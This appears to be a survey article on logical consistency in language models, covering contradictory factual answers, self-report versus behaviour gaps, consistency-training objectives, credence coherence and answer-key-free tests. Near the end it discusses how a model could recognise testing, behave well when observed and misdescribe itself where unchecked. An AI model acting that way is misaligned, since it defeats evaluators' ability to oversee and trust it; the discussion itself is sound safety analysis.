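# Enforcing logical consistency in what language models say about the world and about themselves

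## What it means for a model to contradict itself

Large language models are programs that generate text, and people use them mostly by asking them questions. A model can answer almost any single question well and still contradict itself across several questions, giving answers that cannot all be true. For most of a decade, researchers have tested models for such contradictions, corrected them after the fact, and tried to train models to avoid them.

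A *factual claim* is a model's statement about the world. Its truth doesn't depend on what the model is like, so a reader can check it in a source such as an atlas. A *self-report* is a model's statement about its own behaviour, knowledge, confidence, nature or inner states, and checking it requires examining the model.

A model can contradict itself about facts when it answers two related questions separately. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro. The river is in India and the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, so the answer is no. The model answered No in 198 of 200 runs, reasoning that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern. In separate runs, they asked whether the Salar is south of the river. The answer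 is yes, but the model answered No in 126 of 200 runs, reasoning this time that places on different continents are not south of one another in any practical sense. Contradictions this systematic are rare in the better models. Across 4,834 question pairs, under a strict definition that excludes occasional slips, they occurred in 0.04% of pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and about 13% for GPT-4o-mini.

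A model's description of its own behavior can also contradict what it does. In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, how it handles requests that involve discrimination. It replied that it will not respond to requests that invoke or exemplify stereotypes or discrimination, but it complied with a request to argue that people should ignore non-Western thinkers.

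### Why ordinary training permits both

The reason lies in what developers optimize. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for training models on agreement among their outputs, write out the usual objectives. In supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate good answers, the developer looks for the parameters θ that solve

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

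Here x is a prompt, y is the answer the developer wants, D is the set of training examples, and p is the probability that the model gives to that answer. Reinforcement learning uses no such target answer and instead rewards whatever the model produces. In both cases, each term in the sum covers one prompt and one answer. If the Salar question is in the training data, training penalizes the model for getting it wrong but adds no penalty for contradicting what it said about the river.

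Truths never contradict one another, so training a model to give correct answers might also make it consistent. Pres and colleagues grant that this could happen at scale if the training data cover enough ground, but older evidence suggests that it does not happen readily. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) studied classifiers that decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. If "John is on a train to Berlin" implies "John is traveling to Berlin", and that in turn contradicts "John is having lunch in Berlin", then the train sentence contradicts the lunch sentence too. A classifier that scored about 90% on the standard test broke this rule in about 46% of the cases where it applied. More labelled data did not help. Over the full set of such rules, one model's violation rate was 14.8% whether it was trained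 on a twentieth of the labels or all of them. These models were tiny by today's standards, but developers still mostly score answers one by one.

Wider coverage isn't available for self-reports in the same way, because human writing doesn't record when this particular model will refuse a request. That depends on how the finished model behaves. A model can therefore learn to give plausible descriptions of itself that don't predict anything it does.

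### Consistency, stability and truth

Researchers do not agree on what "consistency" means. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work since 2019 and found many narrow definitions, some of which contradict each other. Three properties in particular need separating.

A set of statements is *logically consistent* if they could all be true together. A *constraint* is a stated relation between answers, such as "if it is a bird, it lays eggs" or "if A is south of B, then B is not south of A". A *consistency check* compares a model's answers with one another to see whether they satisfy a constraint, so it doesn't need an answer key. Constraints also apply to *credences*, which are degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. For example, a model's credences in a statement and in its negation should add up to 1.

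*Answer stability* means giving the same answer when someone rewords a question or asks it again. Many papers call this "self-consistency", but Pres and colleagues use that term for any required relation among a model's outputs. Stability is a weaker demand than logical consistency. Gemini's answer to the first river question was almost perfectly stable, and a model that said Yes to everything would be perfectly stable while contradicting itself every time someone negated a question. *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* (2026) measured how far models' probabilities for a statement and its complement were from adding up to 1, and compared this gap with how much rewording alone changed the probabilities. The gap was larger for every model tested, so sensitivity to wording does not seem enough to explain it.

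Consistency is also distinct from truth. Li and colleagues call a prediction incorrect if it disagrees with the known facts, and a group of predictions inconsistent if it breaks a known rule. Models can be equally accurate but differ widely in consistency. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on 350 questions and logical reformulations of each. GPT-5.4 and the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, both without extended reasoning, each got 98.9% of the original questions right, but their consistency across the reformulations was 86.6% and 60.3%, respectively.

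The river questions show how the properties combine. Suppose a grader marks only the first question, whose right answer is No. Each cell below lists the answer to that question first.

| | Marked answer right | Marked answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | No, then Yes. Both are true. | Yes, then No. Both are false. |
| Inconsistent | No, then No. The unmarked answer is false. | Yes, then Yes. The unmarked answer is true. |

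A set of answers can't be both inconsistent and entirely right, so "inconsistent and right" can only mean that the graded answer was right and another was wrong. A consistency check flags every case in the bottom row, which proves that at least one of the answers is false but not which one. It flags nothing in the top row, not even the pair in which both answers are false.

That pair is a *consistent error*, a wrong answer that a model repeats across rewordings, samples or related questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses a stricter definition that covers only repeated samples. It requires that the model's default answer is wrong and that 15 further answers, drawn at random, all mean the same thing. The table also shows why removing a contradiction does not always help. If a model says No twice, changing either answer satisfies the constraint, but changing the second makes both answers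 correct, while changing the first produces a consistent error.

### What a self-report can agree with

A self-report can agree with the model's other self-reports, its behaviour, or its internal states, and it can easily agree with one of these but not the others.

Agreement among self-reports is the easiest to check, because it only requires asking more questions. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, notes that models usually deny being conscious when asked, may say they are conscious when told to ignore their guidelines, and often describe a human's day when asked for a diary. Šekrst traced such statements through the training of small open models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters. Leaving out the chat template, the hidden markers that show whose turn it is to speak, changed a model's account of itself more than any deliberate rewording did. A developer could presumably remove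 the contradictions by training a model to give the same answer in every setting. But if, as Šekrst argues, a trained denial of consciousness is no better as evidence than a trained affirmation, that consistency would tell us nothing about the model's inner life.

A stricter standard of consistency requires a model's descriptions of itself to match its behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had models rate their own verbosity and then counted the words they wrote. The correlation was 0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found across nine evaluations that models' descriptions of their own behaviour mostly describe AI assistants in general, so a model's self-report may be accurate only because it fits nearly all of them.

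A statement of confidence such as "I get about 70% of maths questions right" is a self-report, but checking it requires an answer key as well as a record of the model's answers.

Agreement with internal states is harder still to establish, because a description can be true without being caused by the state it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developers trained it to say so and not because it inspected itself. The paper therefore requires "grounding" as well as accuracy, meaning that the description would have changed if the internal state had been different. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) likewise requires a causal connection between the state and the report. *Identifying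 Introspection From the Inside* (2026) reserves the word "introspection" for self-reports that match behaviour and report its true cause. In its experiments, models picked up a trained behaviour long before they could report it faithfully, which suggests that learning a behaviour and learning to report it are separate achievements.

### A score for groups of answers

Pres and colleagues offer a general way to write all this down. Take a group of prompts, x₁ to xₙ, and the model's answers to them, y₁ to yₙ. Let R be a relation that may hold among the prompts, and S the relation that must then hold among the answers. The consistency function is

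$$\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_{1:n}) \rightarrow S(y_{1:n})\right] - 1$$

The bracketed term equals 1 if the if-then statement holds and 0 if it fails. So φ is 0 when the answers are related as they should be, and −1 when R holds but S does not. If the prompts are unrelated, φ is 0 whatever the model answers.

For the river questions, R is "the second prompt swaps the two places" and S is "the answers are opposite". Answering No to both questions scores −1, while answering No and then Yes scores 0. Because the model's answers vary from run to run, the scores are averaged. Gemini said No to the first question 99% of the time and to the second 63% of the time. If its other answers were all Yes, independent answers to the two questions would match with probability 0.99 × 0.63 + 0.01 × 0.37, or about 0.63, for an average score of about −0.63. The formula doesn't check answers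 against the facts, so a model that always answered Yes and then No would score a perfect 0 despite being wrong both times.

The formula works only if its constraint is right. One could defend Gemini's two Noes by insisting that "south of" means nothing across continents, although the model's own first answer compared hemispheres. Arcuschin and colleagues filtered out ambiguous pairs for this reason, and they found the same pattern when they compared the latitudes of places at nearly the same longitude. Two statements that contradict each other may also both be false, as "the lake is in Peru" and "the lake is in Chile" are if the lake is in Bolivia. Requiring one True and one False would then penalize a correct model. Pres and colleagues avoid this in their factual example by assuming that the model has already learned one of the two statements as true.

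*Sycophancy*, shifting an answer towards what the user appears to believe or want, is another failure that has the same form. Here R holds when two prompts pose the same question but reveal different user opinions, and S holds when the answers mean the same.

With a self-report, one output is about the other. Let x₁ be the question of how the model handles requests involving discrimination, and y₁ the model's stated rule that it refuses them. Let x₂ be a request for an argument against reading non-Western thinkers, and y₂ the model's response. R holds because x₂ belongs to the class of requests that x₁ is about. S requires y₂ to be what we would expect under the stated rule, which is a refusal. The model complied, so φ is −1.

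There are again two ways to bring the score to 0. *Explanation training* changes the self-report until it predicts the behaviour, so the model now says it will write such things. *Behaviour training* changes the behaviour until it fits the self-report, so the model now refuses. Both give the same score, but a safety team would care which one was used. The formula also doesn't penalise *over-refusal*, the habit of declining harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would never be scored as breaking a rule about what it refuses.

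### Where consistency comes in, and what "belief" means

A developer can address consistency at three points. During testing, a consistency score can help find contradictions and perhaps justify holding back a model that has too many. After the model answers, software can compare several outputs and discard or alter some until those that remain are consistent, which leaves the model itself unchanged. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) takes this approach and warns that automatic removal may suppress valid evidence. Finally, *consistency training* changes the model's future outputs by rewarding agreement among its own outputs or training it to imitate outputs that agree.

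Researchers in this area often say that a model "believes" something, without necessarily implying anything about consciousness. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, start from the philosophical view that a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. They gave each model 16 differently framed prompts about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's credence, could predict held-out responses. It ranked those responses correctly roughly 80 to 95% of the time for the most capable models, and did much worse for weaker ones. Beliefs in this sense need not be perfectly coherent. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact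 coherence in models' probabilities and treats coherence as a matter of degree.

The evidence supports using "belief" for a credence that predicts many of a model's answers, some better than others. Oddly, a model whose answers on some subject followed no pattern would then have no belief there to contradict. This definition also leaves open whether a belief belongs to the model or to a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's credences shift as it reasons through a case, so two conversations with the same model can involve different beliefs.

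## Theory: whether removing contradictions brings claims closer to the truth

### What a contradiction proves about error

Suppose a researcher asks a model about many factual claims and, in separate conversations, about the negation of each. If the model affirms both a claim and its negation, or denies both, exactly one of the two answers is wrong. If it affirms one and denies the other, the answers are either both right or both wrong.

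Let c be the share of pairs on which the model contradicts itself, and w the share on which both of its answers are wrong. A contradictory pair is half wrong and a doubly wrong pair is entirely wrong, so the model's mean error rate is

$$e = \frac{c}{2} + w \;\ge\; \frac{c}{2}$$

A model that contradicts itself on 40% of pairs therefore gets at least 20% of its answers wrong, and a researcher can work this out without an answer key. Gemini's error rate on the two river questions was very close to the minimum implied by its contradictions. It got the first question wrong in 1% of runs and the second in 63%, for a mean error rate of 32%. Its contradiction rate of about 63% implies a mean error rate of at least 31%.

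A model that never contradicts itself can have any error rate, because when c is 0, e equals w, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The error rate also can't exceed 1 − c/2, so a model that contradicts itself every time is wrong exactly half the time. Removing contradictions therefore widens the range of possible error rates in both directions.

Removing contradictions raises accuracy only if the repair changes wrong answers more often than right ones. Suppose a developer resolves each contradiction by flipping one of the two answers, and the flipped answer was the wrong one with probability r. The pair had one error, and now has none with probability r and two with probability 1 − r. If w is the share of pairs with both answers wrong and c is the share that contradict, the error rate goes from w + c/2 to w + c(1 − r), which is lower only if r is above one half. Flipping answers by coin toss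 would remove every contradiction but leave average accuracy unchanged.

The bound also weakens as groups get larger. If 300 answers cannot all be true, we know only that at least one is wrong.

### Credences: a small but guaranteed gain

If the model gives credences instead of plain answers, its contradictions can be repaired in a way that helps even when nobody knows which answer is wrong. The idea goes back to the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, who studied what happens when someone's stated probabilities break the laws of probability. Philosophers had mostly concluded from this that such a person will accept bets that are sure to lose money. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, objected that this is a practical reason for obeying those laws and has nothing to do with whether one's beliefs are true, so he argued from accuracy instead.

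The usual way to score a credence against the facts is squared error, where zero is a perfect score. If a model has credence a in a claim p and credence b in not-p, its total error is (1 − a)² + b² if p is true, and a² + (1 − b)² if p is false.

If a model has credence 0.8 in p and 0.6 in not-p, its credences are *incoherent*, meaning that no assignment of probabilities allows both, because they add up to 1.4 instead of 1. Their total squared error is 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.40 if p is true and 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80 if p is false. Joyce gives a formula for the nearest coherent pair, in which the new credence in p is the average of the old credence in p and 1 minus the old credence in not-p. Here that is the average of 0.8 and 0.4, so the repaired credences are 0.6 in p and 0.4 in not-p.

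| Credence in p | Credence in not-p | Error if p is true | Error if p is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.28 |

The repaired pair in the middle row *dominates* the original, meaning that its error is lower whether p is true or false.

A little geometry explains why. Plot each pair of credences as a point, with the credence in p along one axis and the credence in not-p along the other. The facts must put the truth at (1, 0) or at (0, 1), and the coherent pairs are the points on the straight line between those corners. Drop a perpendicular from (0.8, 0.6) to that line and it lands on (0.6, 0.4). By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the original point to either corner is larger than the squared distance from the repaired point by the square of the perpendicular, which is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. For any claim and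 its negation, this gain comes to

$$\frac{(a + b - 1)^2}{2}$$

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved the general result for any finite list of claims and any *proper* scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if it is continuous and people minimize their expected penalty only by stating their actual credence. Every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival with a lower penalty in every possible case, and no coherent set has a rival that does at least as well in every case. Their proof extends the same picture to more dimensions and a more general notion of distance. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) later relaxed their assumption that the penalty for a set of credences is the sum of the penalties for each credence.

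The result therefore applies to constraints other than negation. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the number of novels George Eliot wrote as an example. If she wrote more than six, she wrote more than five, so nobody should be more confident of the first than of the second. A model might have credence 0.95 in "more than six" and 0.55 in "more than five". In numbers that Predd and colleagues work through, changing these credences to 0.6 and 0.9 lowers the error in all three possible cases. The error falls from 1.105 to 0.37 if she wrote exactly six, but by only 0.035 in the other two cases.

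This result depends on the scoring rule. If we score the original example by plain distance from the truth, without squaring, the credences 0.8 and 0.6 have a total error of 0.8 if p is true and 1.2 if it is false. The coherent pair 0.6 and 0.4 has the same errors, and no coherent pair does better in both cases. But plain distance is not a proper rule. Predd and colleagues show that someone whose real credence is 0.6 could lower the expected penalty by announcing 0.65.

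Joyce derived his result from six axioms about how to measure distance from the truth, rather than simply assuming a scoring rule. Maher argued in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism* that two of the axioms are implausible and that the argument fails without them. Predd and colleagues don't need those axioms, but anyone who uses their theorem to argue for coherence still has to defend the use of proper scoring rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports an objection from the philosopher Ben Levinstein that if how much a claim matters depends on what turns out to be true, the resulting score is no longer proper and the dominance argument fails. This seems to be a real concern for a medical model, because how much its credence about a side effect matters may well depend on whether the patient has the disease.

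Even if all this holds, the guaranteed gain is small. In the worked example, removing the contradiction reduces the error by 0.08, to 0.32 if p is true or 0.72 if p is false. If the two credences had added up to 1.1 instead of 1.4, the guaranteed gain would have been only 0.005. The guarantee also covers only their combined error, not the error of each. If p is true, lowering the credence in p from 0.8 to 0.6 makes that credence less accurate, and the pair improves only because the credence in not-p improves more.

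The guarantee covers only some repairs. The last row of the table shows what happens if a developer trusts the credence in p and lowers the other to match. The result is coherent, but its error is 0.08 if p is true and 1.28 if p is false, which is much worse than before. Only coherent pairs with a credence in p between about 0.55 and 0.63 beat the original in both cases. The others lower the error in one case and raise it in the other. Moving to 0.8 and 0.2 lowers the error on average if claims like p are true more than 60% of the time, but it beats the cautious repair only if they are true more than 70% of the time. It is therefore the better repair for a model whose 80% claims are true 80% of the time, and a bad one for a badly overconfident model. Coherence alone can't distinguish between these models. The choice also depends on the scoring rule, because different proper rules may favour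 different replacements.

### Plain beliefs: the lottery and the preface

Most people ask models for answers rather than probabilities, and the dominance argument doesn't apply to plain answers. Joyce himself notes that a credence can be close to the truth, but a plain belief is either right or wrong, so it can't be moved partway toward the truth.

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a dominance argument against believing contradictory pairs of statements. Each true belief scores R, each false belief scores −W, and suspended judgment scores 0. Someone who believes two statements that cannot both be true can score at most R − W. If W is larger than R, this is below zero, so believing neither statement always scores higher. The argument therefore supports suspending judgment on both statements, but not replacing them with a corrected answer.

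The *lottery paradox*, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg published in 1961, shows why the argument fails for larger groups. A fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and one winner. It seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, since the probability is 0.999. It is also reasonable to believe that one ticket will win. These 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true, but exactly 1,000 of them are, whichever ticket wins. Even if each true belief adds 1 point and each false one subtracts 10, the total is 1,000 − 10 = 990, against 0 for suspending judgment on everything. No other set of beliefs scores higher for every possible winner.

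Dropping the belief that one ticket will win makes the rest consistent, but it discards a truth and keeps the error, so the result is always worse. Dropping the belief that ticket 1 will lose also restores consistency, but it removes the error in only one of 1,000 lotteries and discards a truth in the other 999. Replacing that belief with its opposite, that ticket 1 will win, restores consistency too, but almost certainly turns one error into two.

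*The Paradox of the Preface* (Makinson, 1965) describes an author who believes each statement in a new book but admits in the preface that some must be mistaken, because readers found mistakes in the author's earlier books. The statements and the admission cannot all be true, yet the author seems more sensible for making the admission. If a book makes 300 independent claims, each with a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The author can therefore coherently hold a credence of 0.99 in each claim and 0.95 in "there is a mistake somewhere". The contradiction appears only when the author turns these credences into plain assertions.

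Defenders of consistency have several replies. Makinson himself tentatively replied that each of the author's beliefs is rational but the set of them is not, so the author must change something. He admitted that this might be unwelcome. *The preface paradox dissolved* (1987) describes the difficulty as an apparent duty to give up a belief that the author has a right to keep. *Rational Belief in the Impossible* (1991) defends a weaker norm, on which people can rationally hold inconsistent beliefs as long as they don't know that the beliefs are inconsistent. Jacquette, in *Logic of the Preface Paradox*, denies that the author is inconsistent and separates the book's claims from the preface's by indexing them differently. Makinson later came to accept, in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes* (2012), that inconsistent beliefs can be rational, and he looked for criteria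 for when to keep them. He also concluded that under uncertainty we can't safely join separately justified conclusions into a single conclusion.

The weaker norm is awkward for anyone who tests models, because a consistency check is a way of finding out that a set of answers is inconsistent. Makinson's first answer, even if correct, gives the author no way to choose which belief to change, and accuracy depends entirely on that choice. If a model has answered 300 questions and someone asks it whether all 300 answers are right, the sensible reply is no. A constraint that requires the 301 answers to be jointly consistent would penalize that reply, and the easiest way to satisfy it would be to say that all 300 are right. This seems a good reason to apply constraints to small groups of answers, or to credences, rather than to large collections of plain answers.

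### Does consistent reasoning make errors inevitable?

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI that reasons consistently and always answers must make infinitely many mistakes, even on problems that a less consistent AI can solve perfectly.

"Consistent reasoning" here means giving correct answers to all the different sentences that describe the same problem. This is a much stronger requirement than logical consistency or answer stability, since a model that gives the same wrong answer to every rewording would fail it. The result therefore does not apply to mere agreement between answers.

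One of their problems concerns a patient who needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments that deliver the drug at rates a₁ and a₂ per second. The task is to decide how long each treatment should last so that the total time is as short as possible. With rates of 1/10 and 1/2, the patient should get only the faster treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split is correct. This would be trivial if the question always stated the rates as fractions, but Bastounis and colleagues also let a sentence describe a number by giving a computer program that produces better and better approximations to it. Alan Turing introduced this way of defining numbers in 1936.

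An AI that compares two such numbers digit by digit will eventually find a difference if the rates differ, but it will never finish if they are equal. An AI that must always answer therefore has to stop comparing at some point and give an answer. An adversary who has the AI's code can then write a description that runs a copy of the AI to find its answer, and sets the later digits to make that answer wrong.

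If each problem came in only one wording, the trap would disappear. Only one problem in this collection has more than one solution, so a designer could build in the answer to the single sentence that describes it and let the AI compare digits everywhere else. Bastounis and colleagues call this AI, the perfect but inconsistent one in the paradox, SpecialBot. They distinguish their result from the older observation that no program can always determine correctly whether another program will stop running, because no AI can solve the problems in that case, while here one can solve every problem given the right wording.

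They then prove that no checking program can reliably catch the mistakes, even if it has access to a correct solution, and that a checker that uses randomness cannot be right with probability above one half on every input. There will also be correct answers that no AI can prove correct.

An AI can avoid this difficulty if it is allowed to say "I don't know". Bastounis and colleagues prove that there is an AI that takes any wording of the problem and a time limit, and either returns a correct answer with a proof or gives up. With enough time, it answers every problem that has a single solution. It needs the time limit because no program can work out in advance exactly which of these questions it will be able to answer, so it has to try each one and stop when time runs out.

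The mathematics here may well be right, but "consistent reasoning implies fallibility" is a misleading summary of it. SpecialBot may stay silent when it meets an unfamiliar wording, while the consistent AI must answer everything. If the consistent AI could also stay silent, it would not have to make mistakes either, as the result about "I don't know" shows. The errors come from requiring an answer to every question. The checking result is also about the worst case, so a checker could still be right 95% of the time on the questions that people actually ask.

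It's also doubtful how much the theorem applies to present language models. The mistakes it guarantees occur on sentences about as long as the AI's own program, plus at most 3,300 characters if the program is in MATLAB. Bastounis and colleagues reply that the adversary needs only the part of the code that does arithmetic, which is usually small, but a language model has no separate arithmetic section. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 16 gigabytes, and no user will type a question that long. They argue that a true artificial general intelligence could not limit the length of its inputs, because a person with a scrollbar could answer some simple questions of any length, but existing models do. They also show ChatGPT and Gemini failing on examples of the dosage problem. These failures are real, but chatbots in 2024 got plenty of arithmetic wrong for more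 ordinary reasons. The unavoidable mistakes in the dosage problem could also be nearly harmless, because if the AI compares twenty digits before choosing, even the wrong treatment takes almost exactly as long as the right one.

Abstention is useful because it lets a model remove a contradiction without determining which answer is wrong. The error bound then helps, because withdrawing both answers to a contradictory pair always removes exactly one mistake, along with exactly one correct answer. A model that never answers would have no contradictions or errors, but it would also be useless.

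### The case for optimizing consistency

Pres and colleagues know that consistency doesn't guarantee truth, and they don't want models to be perfectly consistent. They argue that several failures, including sycophancy, patchy logical inference and confident mistakes, have a common cause in training that scores each answer separately. They think that fixing these failures one at a time is unlikely to work. Consistency offers a training signal that often doesn't require known correct answers, at a time when developers are running short of new human text. They also expect judging whether two answers agree to be easier than writing the right answer, so existing models could do much of the judging. And they hope that training on some constraints will teach a general habit of consistency, much as training on some instructions teaches models to follow new ones.

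One of their proposed objectives combines ordinary training with the consistency score φ from the previous section:

$$\max_\theta \left[\, \mathcal{L}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_{1:n}, y_{1:n})\right] \right]$$

Here 𝓛 is the ordinary objective, which rewards good individual answers or keeps the model close to its earlier self, and λ sets the weight on consistency. Since φ does not depend on the facts, any preference for a true pair of answers over a false one has to come from 𝓛 or from what the model already tends to say. This is not a problem when the developer has labels. Without them, the developer has to hope that the model's errors are scattered and its correct answers are consistent with one another, so that the repair picks the right side more than half the time. That is plausible for a capable model on familiar subjects, but much less plausible for a misconception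 that the model holds firmly. Pres and colleagues themselves cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training amplified sycophancy.

They also answer several objections. Critics might say that the method only moves the difficulty, because somebody still has to write the constraints and collect the related questions. They reply that relations are easier to specify than behaviour, and that language models can help with both tasks. The model, or one like it, would then be helping to check its own answers. This could go wrong if the model doing the checking has the same misconceptions, or wrongly labels two compatible claims as contradictory, but the reply seems fair for simple relations such as negation.

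A model could also satisfy its consistency constraints by becoming so vague or cautious that none of its claims could conflict. Pres and colleagues propose training for consistency together with helpfulness and specificity, or adding consistency afterwards while penalizing the model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Either approach should discourage vagueness, but the penalty protects the earlier model's errors as well as its knowledge.

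They concede more on rigidity, accepting that some tasks benefit from flexibility and that forcing a model to respect constraints could make it worse at them. They say it is an open empirical question when consistency training makes a model robust and when it makes it rigid. They add that in high-stakes work, a model that explains its behaviour reliably might be worth having even if it were somewhat less accurate. This may be true, but it defends consistency on the grounds of predictability and gives up the claim that gains in accuracy are enough to justify it. Their framework allows a better answer, since a developer can write the relation R to demand the same medical facts for every user while leaving the tone and the advice free to vary.

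A related worry is that larger, more general models could overtake this approach, as they have often overtaken models with structure built in by hand. Pres and colleagues answer that their constraints apply to a model's outputs and leave its architecture unchanged, so the model keeps all the benefits of scale.

Their most speculative objection is that training for consistency could lead a model to represent itself. A model under pressure to be consistent across many settings could memorize a vast number of separate facts about its behaviour, but it would be simpler to represent "who I am" and "what I tend to do" once and use that everywhere. A model with such a representation might recognize when it is being tested. If it also had bad aims, it could behave well under observation and pursue them elsewhere. This worry applies mainly to constraints that link self-reports to behaviour, since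 training a model to give opposite answers to "Is A further south than B?" and "Is B further south than A?" puts little pressure on it to represent itself.

Pres and colleagues expect consistent models to be easier to oversee despite this objection, though they want developers to keep testing for deception and for awareness of being tested. A model that has learned to describe its behaviour faithfully might report that it intends to deceive, and they note that researchers have recorded a model reporting its own misalignment at least once. They also argue that deception gets harder to sustain as the constraints cover more situations.

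The reply is reasonable where the constraints apply. But a deceptive model would have the most reason to misdescribe itself where nobody can check the description. Such a model could get a perfect consistency score by behaving well in every tested situation and saying that it would.

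## Logical tests of factual answers without an answer key

To catch a model contradicting itself about facts, a researcher can start with almost any claim, without knowing whether it is true, and write further claims whose truth depends on it. These usually use negation ("p is false"), conjunction ("p and q are both true"), disjunction ("at least one of p and q is true") or implication ("if q is true, so is r").

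### Building a test from a fact

Let p be "Lake Baikal is in Russia" and q be "Lake Baikal is the deepest lake in the world". Then q implies a third claim, r, "Lake Baikal is deeper than Lake Tanganyika". The researcher turns each claim into a question and asks it in a fresh conversation, because within a single conversation the model could match its earlier answers, and the test would miss contradictions between what it tells different users.

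The answers then have to satisfy these constraints:

| Claim | Yes/No answers | Credences |
|---|---|---|
| Not p | The opposite of the answer to p | Adds up to 1 with the credence in p |
| p and q | Yes exactly when p and q both got Yes | At most the lower of the two credences, and at least their sum minus 1 |
| p or q | Yes exactly when p or q, or both, got Yes | At least the higher of the two credences, and at most their sum |
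| r, which follows from q | Yes if q got Yes | At least the credence in q |

Suppose a model says that Baikal is in Russia, that it is not false that Baikal is in Russia, that Baikal is the deepest lake, and that both claims are true. But it says no when asked whether at least one of them is true, and it denies that Baikal is deeper than Tanganyika. The negation and conjunction checks pass and the other two fail, so the violation rate is 50%.

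The failed implication check shows that the model is wrong about either the deepest lake or Tanganyika, but not which. An atlas would show that the Tanganyika answer is wrong. If the model had denied that Baikal is the deepest lake, and therefore denied the conjunction too, its answer about Tanganyika would have passed the check. The model would then have made more errors (four instead of two) but fewer violations (one instead of two).

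In *Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking*, Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues (2024) built tests like this from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as triples such as (Lake Baikal, located in, Russia). They gave models relevant facts from the graph and asked whether each statement was true. A model was consistent on "p and q" if it judged it true exactly when it judged both p and q true. The models were often inconsistent, especially on more complex statements.

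The test by Ghosh and colleagues still relies partly on an answer key. To negate a fact, they replaced its object with another from the graph, which might turn "Lake Baikal is in Russia" into "Lake Baikal is in Peru". Two such statements can both be false, so the requirement that a model accept exactly one of them holds only if the graph confirms that one is true.

In one case, a model had a consistency of 1.00 but an accuracy of 0.25. The statements in that test were built with one of De Morgan's laws, such as the rule that "neither p nor q" means "not p and not q". A model could get these scores by accepting every statement in a set where only a quarter are true.

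### Which relations still fail

Even plain negation remains difficult for language models. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to ordinary questions with their answers to negated versions, using six existing benchmarks that cover facts, reasoning and images. A question about where someone was born, for example, might become one about where they were not born. Open and commercial models changed their answers only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time. Otherwise they gave the same answer to both questions, which cannot be right for both. When they did change their answer, the new one was still in the right category, such as a place, 87.2% to 97.8% of the time. The models seem to recognize what kind of answer a question calls for but often overlook the negation.

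*Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* found that GPT-5.4 did much better on single negations than on nested ones, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". Its consistency was only 50% on nested negations, compared with 84% on conditional fallacies, such as inferring from a wet street that it rained because rain makes streets wet, and 86% on propositional logic, which covers "and", "or" and "if". Prompting models to reason step by step made little difference. Explicit reasoning helped with nested negations and conditional fallacies, but it introduced a new failure with quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

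The 50% figure probably overstates how often users would run into the problem, because these questions came from templates and people rarely stack negations in conversation. The better models almost never contradicted themselves in the simple comparisons described earlier, such as which of two places is further south. A violation rate is hard to interpret without knowing which relations the test covered and how they were worded.

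### Questions nobody can answer yet

Consistency checks are most valuable when no answer key exists. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked how people could find mistakes in a system that is better than they are at its task. In one example, a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 World Cup. To be consistent, it must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, whether or not 50% is a good estimate, because a team can't win the tournament without getting through that stage.

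Fluri and colleagues began with Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board does not change who is winning. Leela scores positions from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and across 200,000 such positions, its score changed by more than 0.5 in 0.09% of cases. When the researchers used an algorithm to search for failures, they found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A model can therefore have a low violation rate on random questions and still make serious mistakes.

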